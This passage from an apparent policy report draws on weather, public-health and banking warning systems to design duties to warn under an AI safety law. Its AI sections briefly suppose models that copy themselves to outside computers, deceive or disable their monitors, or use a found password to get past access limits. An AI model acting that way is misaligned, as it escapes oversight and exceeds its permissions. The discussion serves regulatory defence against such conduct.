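2. The water system must inform the affected households within a period that the EPA sets.
3. If it doesn't, the EPA must consult the state's governor within 24 hours of learning of the failure. The two have at most another 24 hours to agree on a plan for telling the households.
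4. If they can't agree, or if the governor doesn't inform the households within 24 hours after the consultation, the EPA must inform them as soon as practicable.

The section also requires that the message to these households cover the health effects of the lead, what the water system is doing about it, and the need to find other water in the meantime.

The 2016 law is probably the best model in American law for a duty to warn when several bodies share responsibility. In Flint, each authority could believe that another was responsible for the next step. The law sets out who must warn first, by what deadline, and who must warn if the first body fails to. The local body still warns first, which makes sense because a water company knows which houses it supplies.

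The law was slow to take effect because its 24-hour deadline for water systems depended on a detailed EPA regulation. The agency completed the regulation in 2021, and systems did not have to comply until October 2024. A drafter who wants a duty to apply sooner could have the deadline take effect on a fixed date, whether or not the agency has finished its rules.

### When politicians control the message

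Two American episodes show how little a duty to run a warning service protects the people who do the warning.

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the coast, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham wrote that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". The office was right, but five days later NOAA sided with the President in an unsigned statement and criticised the office for speaking "in absolute terms" that didn't match the forecast probabilities at the time.

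Investigators later sided with the forecasters. In 2020 an outside panel found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and a senior aide had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the department had run a flawed process that gave too little attention to NOAA's views, and that the statement had undercut the Weather Service's forecasts. Jacobs stayed in the job, and in 2025 President Trump nominated him to lead NOAA again.

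No statute protected the Birmingham office's judgement, although the law did protect its existence. Congress put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of storm warnings, so a department that overrules a forecast office is arguably using its legal authority. The forecasters' protection came from NOAA's own integrity policy, which the agency could rewrite. The policy worked only afterwards, by establishing who had been at fault. The practical safeguard was that the local office could post its correction without asking anyone in Washington, so people in Alabama had the right information within minutes. The later statement could only make them less inclined to believe the next message.

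In January 2025 the interference came before publication. On 21 January, the day after President Trump returned to office, the acting health secretary told the department's agencies not to issue public documents or communications until a presidential appointee had reviewed them. The order was to last until 1 February and covered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. On 23 January, for the first time in more than 60 years, the CDC failed to publish its weekly report on disease and deaths, which doctors and local health officials rely on. Journalists reported that the missing issue was to include studies of bird flu, which was then spreading among American cattle. The CDC resumed the report on 6 February.

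New administrations commonly pause regulations, and the department described this pause as short and allowed exceptions for urgent matters. But an appointee had to recognise that a matter was urgent, which is hard with an unusual disease whose importance becomes clear only when specialists read about it. No statute set a date for the weekly report, so missing a week broke no legal deadline. The International Health Regulations still required the United States to notify WHO of potentially serious outbreaks, so the law protected warnings to WHO better than warnings to American doctors.

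The memo that announced the pause also let agencies seek exemptions for communications that a statute required. That is a practical argument for putting a duty to warn, with a deadline, into an act of parliament. An official with a legal deadline can point to the law instead of having to persuade a newly arrived appointee that publication would be wise.

### Must or may for an AI institute

Suppose an AI safety institute finds in testing that a model can competently help someone make a dangerous virus. If the law provides only that the institute "may" warn, the director can weigh the danger against the developer's goodwill, the minister's interest in investment and the chance that the test was misleading. Some of these are good reasons to wait, but the director doesn't have to say which one was decisive. Flint's regulators had a similar power and used their doubts about it as a reason to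 leave the next step to somebody else.

"Must" removes that option, but it has two problems. An institute can avoid the duty by never concluding that a danger is significant, as the Systemic Risk Board can. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a written finding, either way, within a fixed number of days after certain test results. Developers who submit to testing voluntarily may also stop doing so, which is why "must" works better where the law also gives the institute a right of access to the models. Where access depends on developers' goodwill, a drafter might reasonably begin with "must" for warnings to governments and "may" for warnings to the public.

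Japan's division between listed and unlisted hazards would work well in an AI law. The law could list the dangers that legislators already understand, such as help with biological weapons or the theft of a model's weights, and require a warning for those. For everything else, the institute would be allowed, but not required, to warn, since nobody can list in advance every way a new model might cause harm. The list would need regular revision. Japan has just extended its emergency warnings to floods, more than 70 years after the original act.

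A developer knows which customers use a faulty model and can reach them within the hour, whereas the institute may not have their addresses. An AI law could therefore follow the American lead rule and give the developer the first duty to warn affected customers. The institute would have to warn them if the developer had not done so within 24 hours. California's SB 53 gives the state's emergency office no such fallback duty.

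### Confidential or public

A public warning about AI can increase the danger, just as a warning about a bank can start a run. Malicious users could learn which model helps with weapons, and attackers could learn where to find an unrepaired security flaw. In such cases the institute should first warn the people who can reduce the danger: the developer, the companies that host the model, laboratories that sell genetic material, or hospitals with exposed computers. The public can do little about most of these dangers directly.

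But the case for secrecy weakens with time. Once the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model, publication is of little use to attackers but very useful to other developers, whose models may have the same fault. If the developer refuses to fix it, publicity may be the only pressure left. The Board's voting rules don't account for this, because a minority can keep a warning secret indefinitely and nobody has to reconsider. An AI law could instead make a warning public after, say, 30 days unless a majority of the deciding committee voted to extend the delay, and each extension would expire too. The institute would also publish the number of warnings it was holding back, without details, so that outsiders could see whether it was carrying out its duty at all.

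The Board's practice of telling ministers first is harder to justify for AI. A government courting a developer's investment would have a reason to use the notice to press for the warning not to be published. The government still needs to know before the public does, because it may have to prepare a response. A fixed notice of a day or two, with no right to postpone publication, would meet that need. Giving the developer a right to publish its reply alongside the warning, as the Board's addressees have, would have little downside and might reveal errors.

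### One official voice or several

A Japanese-style ban on other people's warnings would be a mistake for AI. Such a ban suits an agency that sees most of the evidence first, which AI institutes don't. Developers, academics, security firms and ordinary users all find faults that an institute has missed. In Flint, engineers and a paediatrician were right while officials were disputing their results. In the United States, a ban would also almost certainly violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

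Letting anyone issue warnings has drawbacks. AI companies have an interest in publicising their rivals' faults, and people who hear a new alarm every week may stop listening. It would help to reserve the label "official AI warning" for the institute. Others could still warn in their own name, but faking an official warning would be an offence. Where several public bodies share the work, for example one for cyberattacks and another for biological risks, they could publish through a single portal modelled on Germany's, with each answerable for its own entries.

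None of this would stop a minister from contradicting the institute. Rules against taking or giving instructions, like the Systemic Risk Board's, would help, and so would letting the institute publish without anyone's approval. A law could also require any government statement disputing an official warning to name the official responsible and cite its evidence. The NOAA statement on Dorian was unsigned, and investigators did not establish who was behind it until the following summer.

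## Setting the conditions that trigger a warning

An agency with a duty to warn also needs to know when to issue a warning. Weather services mostly go by measurements, such as the size of hailstones. Health law uses a short set of questions, and bank supervisors start from a published number that a committee may overrule. The drafter of an AI warning law could use any of these approaches, but would have far less evidence about where to set the trigger.

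### Thresholds for storms and rain

The US National Weather Service issues a severe thunderstorm warning for hail at least one inch across or wind of at least 58 miles per hour. Forecasters can issue the warning before either arrives if radar or a trained spotter gives them reason to expect it. Lightning is not a criterion, because every thunderstorm has it.

The agency sets these numbers in its own instructions, so it can change them without asking Congress. In 2010 it raised the nationwide hail threshold from three-quarters of an inch to one inch, because smaller hail rarely does much damage and people could start ignoring warnings if they were issued for it often. In 2021 it added two higher grades, "considerable" for hail of 1.75 inches or wind of 70 miles per hour, and "destructive" for hail of 2.75 inches or wind of 80 miles per hour. Only a destructive storm sets off an automatic alert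 on mobile phones in the area.

Anyone can check such a threshold afterwards with a simple measurement, but it does not account for who is in the storm's path. A gust of 57 miles per hour does not meet the criterion even if it kills people at an outdoor concert, while a slightly stronger gust over empty desert does.

Japan's emergency warnings, which began in August 2013, cover rain so heavy that an area would expect it only once in several decades. The threshold varies by area because rain that is routine on a southern island could overwhelm the drains and hillsides of a drier region. For some hazards the Japan Meteorological Agency instead uses a fixed threshold nationwide, such as a forecast tsunami of more than three metres. The rarity standard needs decades of records, and a changing climate makes those records a poorer guide each year.

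Until 2026, people in Japan also had to work out from a message's name how serious it was. A landslide alert called for more urgent action than a heavy rain warning, but the names did not make this clear. Since late May 2026 the agency has put a number in the title of its messages on river floods, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges. Level 2 is an advisory, level 3 a warning, level 4 a new "danger warning" and level 5 an emergency warning. The numbers match the country's evacuation scale. At level 3, older people and others who need more time should leave dangerous places, and at level 4 everyone should. At level 5 a disaster may already have begun, and it may no longer be safe to leave. Because the most alarming level comes too late for leaving, the most useful action, there is good reason to define each level by what people should do.

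In Britain, Met Office forecasters rate the weather's expected impact on people as very low, low, medium or high, and rate the likelihood of that impact on the same scale. Together, the ratings identify a cell in a sixteen-cell matrix, and the cell's colour determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. Only a high likelihood of high impact gives red. Yellow covers both minor disruption that is likely and severe disruption that is unlikely. These call for different preparations, so the Met Office publishes the matrix with each warning and marks the cell.

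This method lets forecasters issue different warnings for the same wind speed. For example, an October gale brings down more trees than an equally strong one in January, because many trees still have their leaves in October. But no instrument measures "medium impact", so an outsider who thinks a warning should have been amber can only challenge the forecaster's opinion with their own.

### The four questions of the International Health Regulations

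A new disease may have no known measurements, so the International Health Regulations rely on questions. Governments use the decision instrument in Annex 2 to determine whether to notify WHO of an event. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the annex with the latest changes.

The International Health Regulations list four diseases for which a single case is always notifiable: smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, point out that the polio entry used to cover only the wild virus and now includes vaccine-derived strains.

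For everything else, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, it doesn't notify WHO for the time being but must reassess the event when it learns more.

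Officials must always ask the questions about events of unknown cause and about certain diseases that have spread quickly before, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. The 2024 amendments added an explicit reference to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. Phelan and Gostin think such clusters would probably have required an assessment anyway.

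The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 shows how the questions work. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rarer relative of the one that causes most Ebola epidemics. The answers below draw on WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which declared the emergency, and on a situation report WHO (2026) published a few days later.

| Question | Answer | Evidence by mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
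| Serious impact? | Yes | 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province, and at least four deaths among health workers |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Clusters of unexplained deaths, from a virus last reported in the country in 2012 |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, with no apparent link to each other |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | WHO advised all other countries not to close their borders |

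Officials might well have reached the same answer before anyone knew which virus was responsible. Four health workers at one hospital caught the disease and died within four days. The annex's guidance lists cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact, and such a cluster of deaths is plainly unusual, so officials could already have answered yes to two of the annex's questions.

But somebody has to notice the event and ask the questions. The first known patient fell ill on 25 April, and a laboratory confirmed the virus 19 days later, on 14 May. WHO attributes the delay to clinicians not suspecting Ebola while illnesses with similar symptoms were circulating. One common testing machine cannot detect Bundibugyo virus.

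### How reliably officials apply the questions

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), tested whether officials in different countries would reach the same decisions. They sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the 193 national offices responsible for contact with WHO, and 142 replied. For each event, the offices answered the four questions and then said whether it was notifiable. Seven international experts judged the same events, and their verdict counted as correct if at least five agreed. The experts found five events notifiable and four not, but too few agreed on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

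The median office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events (a sensitivity of 80%) but only two of the four non-notifiable ones (a specificity of 50%). The offices agreed on plainly grave events, such as pneumonia that was killing health workers. They divided almost evenly over a moderate rise in dengue fever, because the annex does not specify how large a rise has to be to count as serious.

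They also disagreed about what "unusual" meant. In one event, a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic appeared locally. Resistance has been growing for decades, so an official could call the event expected, although it was rare and alarming.

About 64% of the offices broke the two-yes rule at least once, usually by answering yes twice and then deciding that the event was not notifiable. These departures seem to have been partly good judgement. Haustein and colleagues calculated that strict use of the rule would have caught hardly any more of the notifiable events, and that the median office would have correctly dismissed only one of the four events that were not notifiable.

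Nine events are too few for precise percentages, but *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real past events. One investigator applied the four questions strictly, using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The instrument flagged 44 of the 46 events that were of international concern (a sensitivity of about 96%) and 80 of the 129 that were not (a specificity of 38%).

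The investigator's answers on travel and trade restrictions matched the experts' verdict for 96% of events, and those on international spread matched for 81%. The answers matched for only 58% of events on whether the event was unusual, and for 50% on whether it was serious. A drafter who borrows the instrument should therefore work hardest on defining "serious" and "unusual".

Both studies tested judgement on paper, which is the easier part of the task. The offices in the survey did not have to deal with a minister worried about tourism or a hospital that had failed to pass on its records. The problem may lie less in the instrument than in the governments that are supposed to use it. An audit quoted by Haustein and colleagues found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information to WHO".

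### When an event becomes an international emergency

The two-yes rule determines only whether a country must tell WHO about an event that *may* be an international emergency. To declare a PHEIC, the Director-General has to find an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for private notifications than for public alarms, since a needless notification takes a few officials an afternoon to handle, while a needless alarm can drive tourists away from a country.

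The Regulations do not define "extraordinary". They list what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected governments;
- the decision instrument;
- the advice of the expert committee;
- scientific principles and evidence;
- the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with travel.

In May 2026 WHO treated uncertainty about an outbreak as a reason for alarm. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than official figures indicated. An agency that waited for reliable figures would have missed the best time to warn.

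The Director-General declared that emergency three days after the laboratory confirmation and before the expert committee had met. Article 12 allows this on one reading. If the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General must ask the committee what to recommend. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the committee procedure also covers whether there is an emergency. But the text isn't entirely clear, because another paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things to consider before any determination.

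The same criteria had produced a very different result in 2014. Liberia confirmed its first Ebola cases at the end of March, about a week after Guinea had identified the virus, so the disease had already crossed a border. WHO declared a PHEIC only on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold (The Local, *Report slams WHO's 'poor' response to Ebola*, 2015). By May 2015 more than 11,000 people had died. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO staff had raised the possibility of an emergency declaration two months before it came (Cheng and Satter, *Emails*, 2015). According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the scale of the epidemic was clear by May or June, but WHO was still sensitive to criticism that it had been alarmist about influenza in 2009. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, found "significant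 and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

The problem was that nothing obliged the Director-General to apply the criteria by a particular date. The criteria themselves were probably not at fault, since a deadly disease spreading between poor countries with weak hospitals fits them easily. Article 12 allows 48 hours for reaching agreement with the affected government, but that period begins only once the Director-General thinks an emergency is occurring. A Director-General who never reaches that view, or never says so, therefore misses no deadline. The 2024 amendments did not change this.

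A deadline can require an agency to decide whether there is an emergency without requiring it to declare one. Suppose the Regulations had required WHO to publish a yes or no decision within seven days of confirmed cases in a second country, and another every month while the outbreak lasted. The first decision would have been due in early April 2014. WHO might reasonably have said no, but it would then have had to defend that answer in May, June and July as the number of deaths rose.

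A fast warning is not enough either. Despite the prompt alarm in May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed Ebola cases by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). War and distrust kept health teams away from many patients.

The pandemic emergency, the higher level that took effect in September 2025, has more detailed criteria. The event must first qualify as a PHEIC and be a communicable disease, so a chemical leak could never reach this level. It must then meet four conditions:

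- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The 2026 Ebola epidemic has not reached this level. WHO gave no reasons for this finding in its May statement, but it rated the risk as very high within the country and low globally.

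In Phelan and Gostin's reading of the amendments, the new level brings no separate powers and mainly gives WHO a stronger term for the worst cases. Governments turned down a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert", so WHO still has no formal way to warn of events that fall short of an emergency. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Germany and Brazil, have rejected the 2024 amendments, some only until their parliaments approve the text.

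### A number that a committee may overrule

Bank supervisors use a trigger that leads to a requirement on banks, but its design would also work for a warning. It is based on the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures whether a country's borrowing has grown unusually fast. Statisticians divide the total debt of households and businesses by the country's yearly output (GDP), then subtract the ratio's long-term trend. If debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

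In 2010 the Basel Committee, where the world's main bank supervisors agree common standards, published a rule that turns this gap into a suggested "countercyclical buffer". This is extra capital that banks build up in good times so that they can absorb losses in bad ones. At a gap of 2 points or less the suggested buffer is zero, and at 10 points or more it is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are. In between, it rises in a straight line:

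buffer (%) = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives 2.5 × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital. The committee chose 2 and 10 by looking at how the gap had behaved before past banking crises. It wanted the buffer to start growing early enough for banks to build it gradually, and to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

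The rule is only a guide, partly because it can give a badly wrong result in a recession. Suppose a country has debt of 150 and output of 100, so its debt ratio is 150%, exactly on trend. If output falls by 5% and debt stays the same, the ratio rises to about 158%. With the trend still at 150%, the gap is nearly 8 points, and the rule gives a buffer of about 1.8% just when supervisors want banks to keep lending.

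The gap can also stay too low for years after a crash, because the credit boom before it pulls the trend upwards and makes new borrowing look modest by comparison. The figures arrive months late as well. In a poorer country, a rapid rise in credit may only mean that more people have bank accounts and mortgages.

Britain's Financial Policy Committee has shown the value of judgement by departing from the guide. It cut the buffer from 1% to zero when the pandemic hit in March 2020. It later raised the buffer to 2%, effective July 2023, although the British gap was well below zero and the formula alone would have implied no buffer.

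Authorities could easily use this discretion as an excuse for doing nothing. To guard against that, European Union law requires each national authority to calculate the guide every quarter and publish it beside the rate it has chosen, with a justification that outsiders can judge. The Health Regulations do not require the Director-General to publish anything comparable when an outbreak is growing but no emergency has been declared.

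### Why training compute is not a trigger

Current AI laws also contain numbers, but these are tools for deciding whom the law covers rather than danger thresholds. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These figures are useful for deciding coverage because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and an official can check it without understanding what the model does.

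A country might likewise decide to inspect every dam more than 15 metres high. A dam's height is a reason to watch it, but isn't evidence that it is cracking.

Compute is also a poor trigger because a warning issued whenever a model passed 10²⁶ operations would give the public little more information than that a company had spent a lot of money. A model crosses that threshold once, during training, and stays above it. The danger it poses can change in an afternoon if thieves copy it, somebody finds a way around its safeguards, or its developer connects it to tools that let it act on other computers. Better training methods also let later models match earlier ones with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold can be more dangerous than one above it.

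### A capability threshold for AI

The closest AI counterpart to one-inch hail would be a result in a test of what a model can do. Suppose an AI safety institute recruits people with no laboratory training and asks them to complete a difficult but harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a dangerous virus. All of them may use the internet, and half may also use the model. If 10% of those without the model succeed and 40% of those with it do, the model has added 30 percentage points. Like the credit gap, this figure measures the distance from a baseline, so it excludes what people could already do without the model.

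The law could then borrow the Basel approach. The institute would have to warn above a published figure, say 20 points, or publish its reasons for not warning, with dangerous details removed. It could still warn below that figure if other evidence worried it. It is right to make silence harder to justify than a warning when the possible harm is very large, though the harm from false alarms limits how far to take this.

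The main weakness of this threshold is that nobody has enough of a record of AI catastrophes to judge whether 20 points is too high or too low. The Basel Committee, by contrast, could look back at many banking crises, and American forecasters know from insurance claims and damaged roofs what one-inch hail does. The first figure for AI would therefore be a political choice, and legislators should state this in the law and require the institute to revise the figure.

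The result would also depend on the testers, because a skilled team with good software can get a model to do more than a hurried team can. The law would therefore have to require a minimum standard of effort. A trial with human volunteers can take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Automated tests take hours but are less like what a criminal would do.

The British matrix suits AI better than Japan's rarity standard, because frontier AI has no decades of history to compare with. An institute could rate the likelihood and the impact of a danger separately and publish both, so that a hospital would know whether it faced a likely but minor problem or an unlikely but disastrous one. However, the institute's first ratings would be little more than educated guesses.

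### Events that AI developers would always have to report

Smallpox is always notifiable because one case is enough to show that something has gone badly wrong, even if the patient recovers. An AI law could list events of the same kind, which developers would report whether or not anyone had come to harm:

- someone copies all or a usable part of a frontier model's weights without permission;
- a model copies itself to, or takes control of, a computer outside its developer's or user's control;
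- a user gets past a released model's safeguards and obtains workable instructions for a weapon of mass destruction;
- a model disables or deceives the systems that monitor it, outside a test designed to provoke this.

This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which mostly don't require a warning until harm has occurred. It would also save time, since nobody would need to debate how serious the theft of a model's weights was.

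The list lacks the case definitions that make the health list workable. Annex 2 refers officials to WHO's definition of each disease, and a laboratory can confirm whether a patient has smallpox. No test can show whether a model "deceived" its monitors or merely produced a misleading summary of its work. Without definitions, a cautious developer might report hundreds of trivial cases while a less cautious one reported none. The institute could write the definitions in a separate document, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and update it more often than Parliament or Congress could amend the list.

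### Four questions for everything else

No list will include the first incident of a new kind, so the law also needs a decision instrument. The version below keeps the structure of Annex 2, including its rule that two yes answers require notification. The developer would answer the questions first, and the institute would also answer them when it heard of an event from someone other than the developer.

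| Question | Answer yes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the harm serious? | The event caused, or could cause if repeated, a death, a serious injury or more than $10 million of damage |
| 2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The developer's published safety assessment did not predict it, or the safeguard described there failed |
| 3. Could it spread? | Other developers' models probably have the same fault, or the harm could continue after the developer switches the model off |
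| 4. Is outside help needed? | The developer cannot contain the event alone within 24 hours |

The $10 million and 24-hour figures are starting points for debate, included because officials given only the word "serious" disagreed so much.

For AI, the third question needs a narrower meaning than it has for disease. A virus has to travel between countries, but a popular AI model is already in use in most of them when a fault appears. If worldwide use counted as spread, the answer would nearly always be yes, and one more yes would make almost any event notifiable.

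The fourth question replaces the Health Regulations' question about travel and trade restrictions. That question belongs in the Regulations because one of their purposes is to protect trade. Under an AI law, developers would have to predict how foreign governments might react in order to answer it, which they are poorly placed to do.

Suppose a company's AI model cannot open a database, finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. It does no damage, and the records are of little value. The developer's safety assessment said the model respected access limits, so the answer to the second question is yes. The company can switch the model off and has no sign of the same behaviour elsewhere, so the other answers are no, and it doesn't have to notify the institute yet. A week later, another developer reports the same behaviour in its own model. The answer to the third question changes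 to yes, and with two yes answers the event becomes notifiable. The duty to reassess, which Annex 2 also includes, is therefore as important as the initial assessment.

The second question also has a weakness, because a developer could publish an assessment that predicted every conceivable failure, and then nothing would count as unexpected. For that reason, the answer is also yes if a safeguard fails. The definition also keeps a behaviour from being treated as "normal" merely because researchers have often described it, as happened with antibiotic resistance in the survey.

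A greater problem is that an AI developer would be answering the four questions about its own product, often just before a launch. National health offices may be under pressure from ministers, but they didn't cause the outbreak. The law could reduce this problem by making the developer keep its four answers and its reasons, so that the institute could inspect the events the developer had decided not to report.

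Before passing such a law, legislators could cheaply repeat Haustein and colleagues' experiment. They could give a few dozen invented incidents separately to developers, institute staff and independent experts, and see where their answers differed. Any question on which the experts disagreed would need rewriting.

If the answer to two of the questions were yes, the developer would only have to notify the institute. The institute would then need its own deadline for deciding whether to warn. Seven days would be a reasonable start, with a shorter period for immediate threats to life. The institute should also have to decide again at fixed intervals for as long as the event remained open. Without these deadlines, an AI law could have better criteria than the International Health Regulations and still allow a delay like the one in the summer of 2014, before the World Health Organization declared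 the Ebola outbreak an international emergency.

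## Weighing false alarms against missed events

Lowering the trigger for a warning means an agency misses fewer events but issues more false alarms. Meteorologists have a simple rule for choosing between these errors, and it leads to far more false alarms than most people would expect.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting yourself costs C each time, and that protection prevents a loss of L if the event happens. If the probability of the event is p, going unprotected costs p × L on average. Protection is worth its price when C is less than p × L, which is the same as saying:

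p > C ÷ L

If protecting a shop for a day costs 1 and a flood would cause a loss of 20, protection is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Over 100 days with a 10% chance of a flood each day, protecting the shop every day costs 100, while doing nothing costs about 200, because roughly ten floods cause losses of 20 each. If the daily chance is only 3%, protection still costs 100 but doing nothing costs about 60, so the owner should not protect the shop.

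L is the loss that protection prevents, which may be much less than the total damage. If sandbags save only half the stock, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%.

The probability that justifies acting also differs between recipients. A road department that can spend $4,000 on overtime to avoid $1 million of disruption should act on a chance of snow as low as 0.4%, whereas a factory that would lose a day's output should close only at a much higher probability. An agency that issues a single warning to everybody has to compromise between these thresholds, and a MeteoSwiss study calculates the best one from an economic profile of the recipients. The agency could also publish the probability and let each recipient compare it with their own threshold.

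### Why a well-run agency issues many false alarms

Most dangerous situations don't end in disaster, so if an agency warns whenever the chance of disaster reaches 5%, most of its warnings will be false alarms. Suppose that over 1,000 days, the chance of a flood is 1% on 800 days, 10% on 150 and 40% on 50. On average, there will be 43 floods. The table shows what four policies would cost if everyone acts on every warning, using the same cost of 1 and loss of 20.

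| Policy | Warnings | Floods missed | False alarm ratio | Probability of detection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 43 | – | 0% | 860 |
| Warn at 40% only | 50 | 23 | 60% | 47% | 510 |
| Warn at 10% or more | 200 | 8 | 83% | 81% | 360 |
| Warn every day | 1,000 | 0 | 96% | 100% | 1,000 |

Under the cheapest policy, five out of six warnings (83%) are false alarms. An agency that cut this ratio to 60% would look more accurate, but its public would be worse off by 150.

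The rule gives the lowest loss on average, but an agency that follows it can still have a bad decade through chance. In 2025 Stephenson, a statistician at the University of Exeter, derived formulas for both the expected total loss and its variance. The variance matters to anyone judging an agency on a short record.

### How weather services score themselves

Forecasters compare warnings with events and count the hits, misses and false alarms. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, calculates four scores from such counts. Probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings without a tornado. The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Bias is the number of warnings divided by the number of events, and forecasters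 usually consider a bias of 1 ideal. Under the cost-loss rule, however, a higher bias is better when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, and the cheapest policy in the table has a bias of nearly 5.

In the United States, a local National Weather Service office issues a tornado warning when someone sights a tornado or radar indicates one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025). These offices issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, NOAA's description of the official data. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) made the fullest recent check of these warnings, covering tornadoes up to 2022, in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, which the Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned.

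| Score | Goal | Recent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | At least 72% | Below the goal every year since 2011; published results include 57%, 58% and 61% |
| Lead time | At least 13 minutes | Below the goal every year since 2011; about 8 minutes on average since 2017 |
| False alarm ratio | At most 71% | Goal met in nine of 12 years |

The 8-minute figure is calculated from the evaluators' finding that the official method gives a lead time 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than an older method does. The older method measured the time from the warning to the tornado's touchdown. Since late 2007 the Weather Service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the lead time over all of them, though it still publishes the old definition. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after touchdown.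 The official lead time was 2.65 minutes, even though the first people in the tornado's path had no warning.

The Weather Service's tornado detection and lead times got worse after 2011, while its false alarm record improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause but cite research suggesting that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning. In the spring of 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, where many residents had waited for a second sign of danger after hearing the sirens. If forecasters concluded that people had heard too many sirens, a natural response would have been to issue fewer warnings, even though more tornadoes would then strike without one.

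A single national score also hides which tornadoes forecasters miss. Weather Service staff Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) make this criticism in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, pointing out that the targets are the same however violent the tornado. Weak and moderate tornadoes make up 97% of the total. Bewley and colleagues found that forecasters had met the lead-time goal since 2008 for the other 3%, which do the most damage, so the record on those tornadoes is better than the averages suggest.

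Moving the warning threshold only trades false alarms for missed events, or the reverse. To reduce both, forecasters need better evidence. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the annual review of the National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes a new system that let forecasters in Missouri alert local responders more than two hours before a strong tornado. Worse evidence increases the errors. In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. BBC Science Focus' *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (2026) suggests that missed or delayed balloon launches that morning may have contributed. *Tornado outbreaks catch forecasters by surprise after National Weather Service cuts* (Morris, 2026) links the loss of morning launches to staffing cuts.

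### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The table of floods assumed that everyone obeys every warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, dropped that assumption by adding a compliance rate, q, the share of warnings that people act on. The expected cost of a warned day becomes:

qC + (1 − q)pL

People who comply pay for protection, and the rest risk the loss. If the compliance rate q is the same however often the agency warns, the best threshold is still C ÷ L. If false alarms lower q, the agency should warn less often than that threshold implies.

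In the flood example, the quieter policy warns only at a 40% chance of flooding. If people act on 90% of its warnings, it costs 545. Warning at 10% or more still costs less unless compliance under that policy drops below 63%. The case for the quieter policy therefore needs evidence that false alarms deter more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have acted, not just that they annoy people.

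The best evidence that false alarms have a large effect comes from deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on United States tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether more people died or were injured where the recent false alarm ratio was higher, controlling for differences such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer lead times prevented about as many casualties as the accompanying false alarms caused, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

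This finding seriously challenges the simple rule. But the study recorded casualties, not behaviour, so it could not show that the victims had heard earlier warnings and stopped believing them. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the data did not capture.

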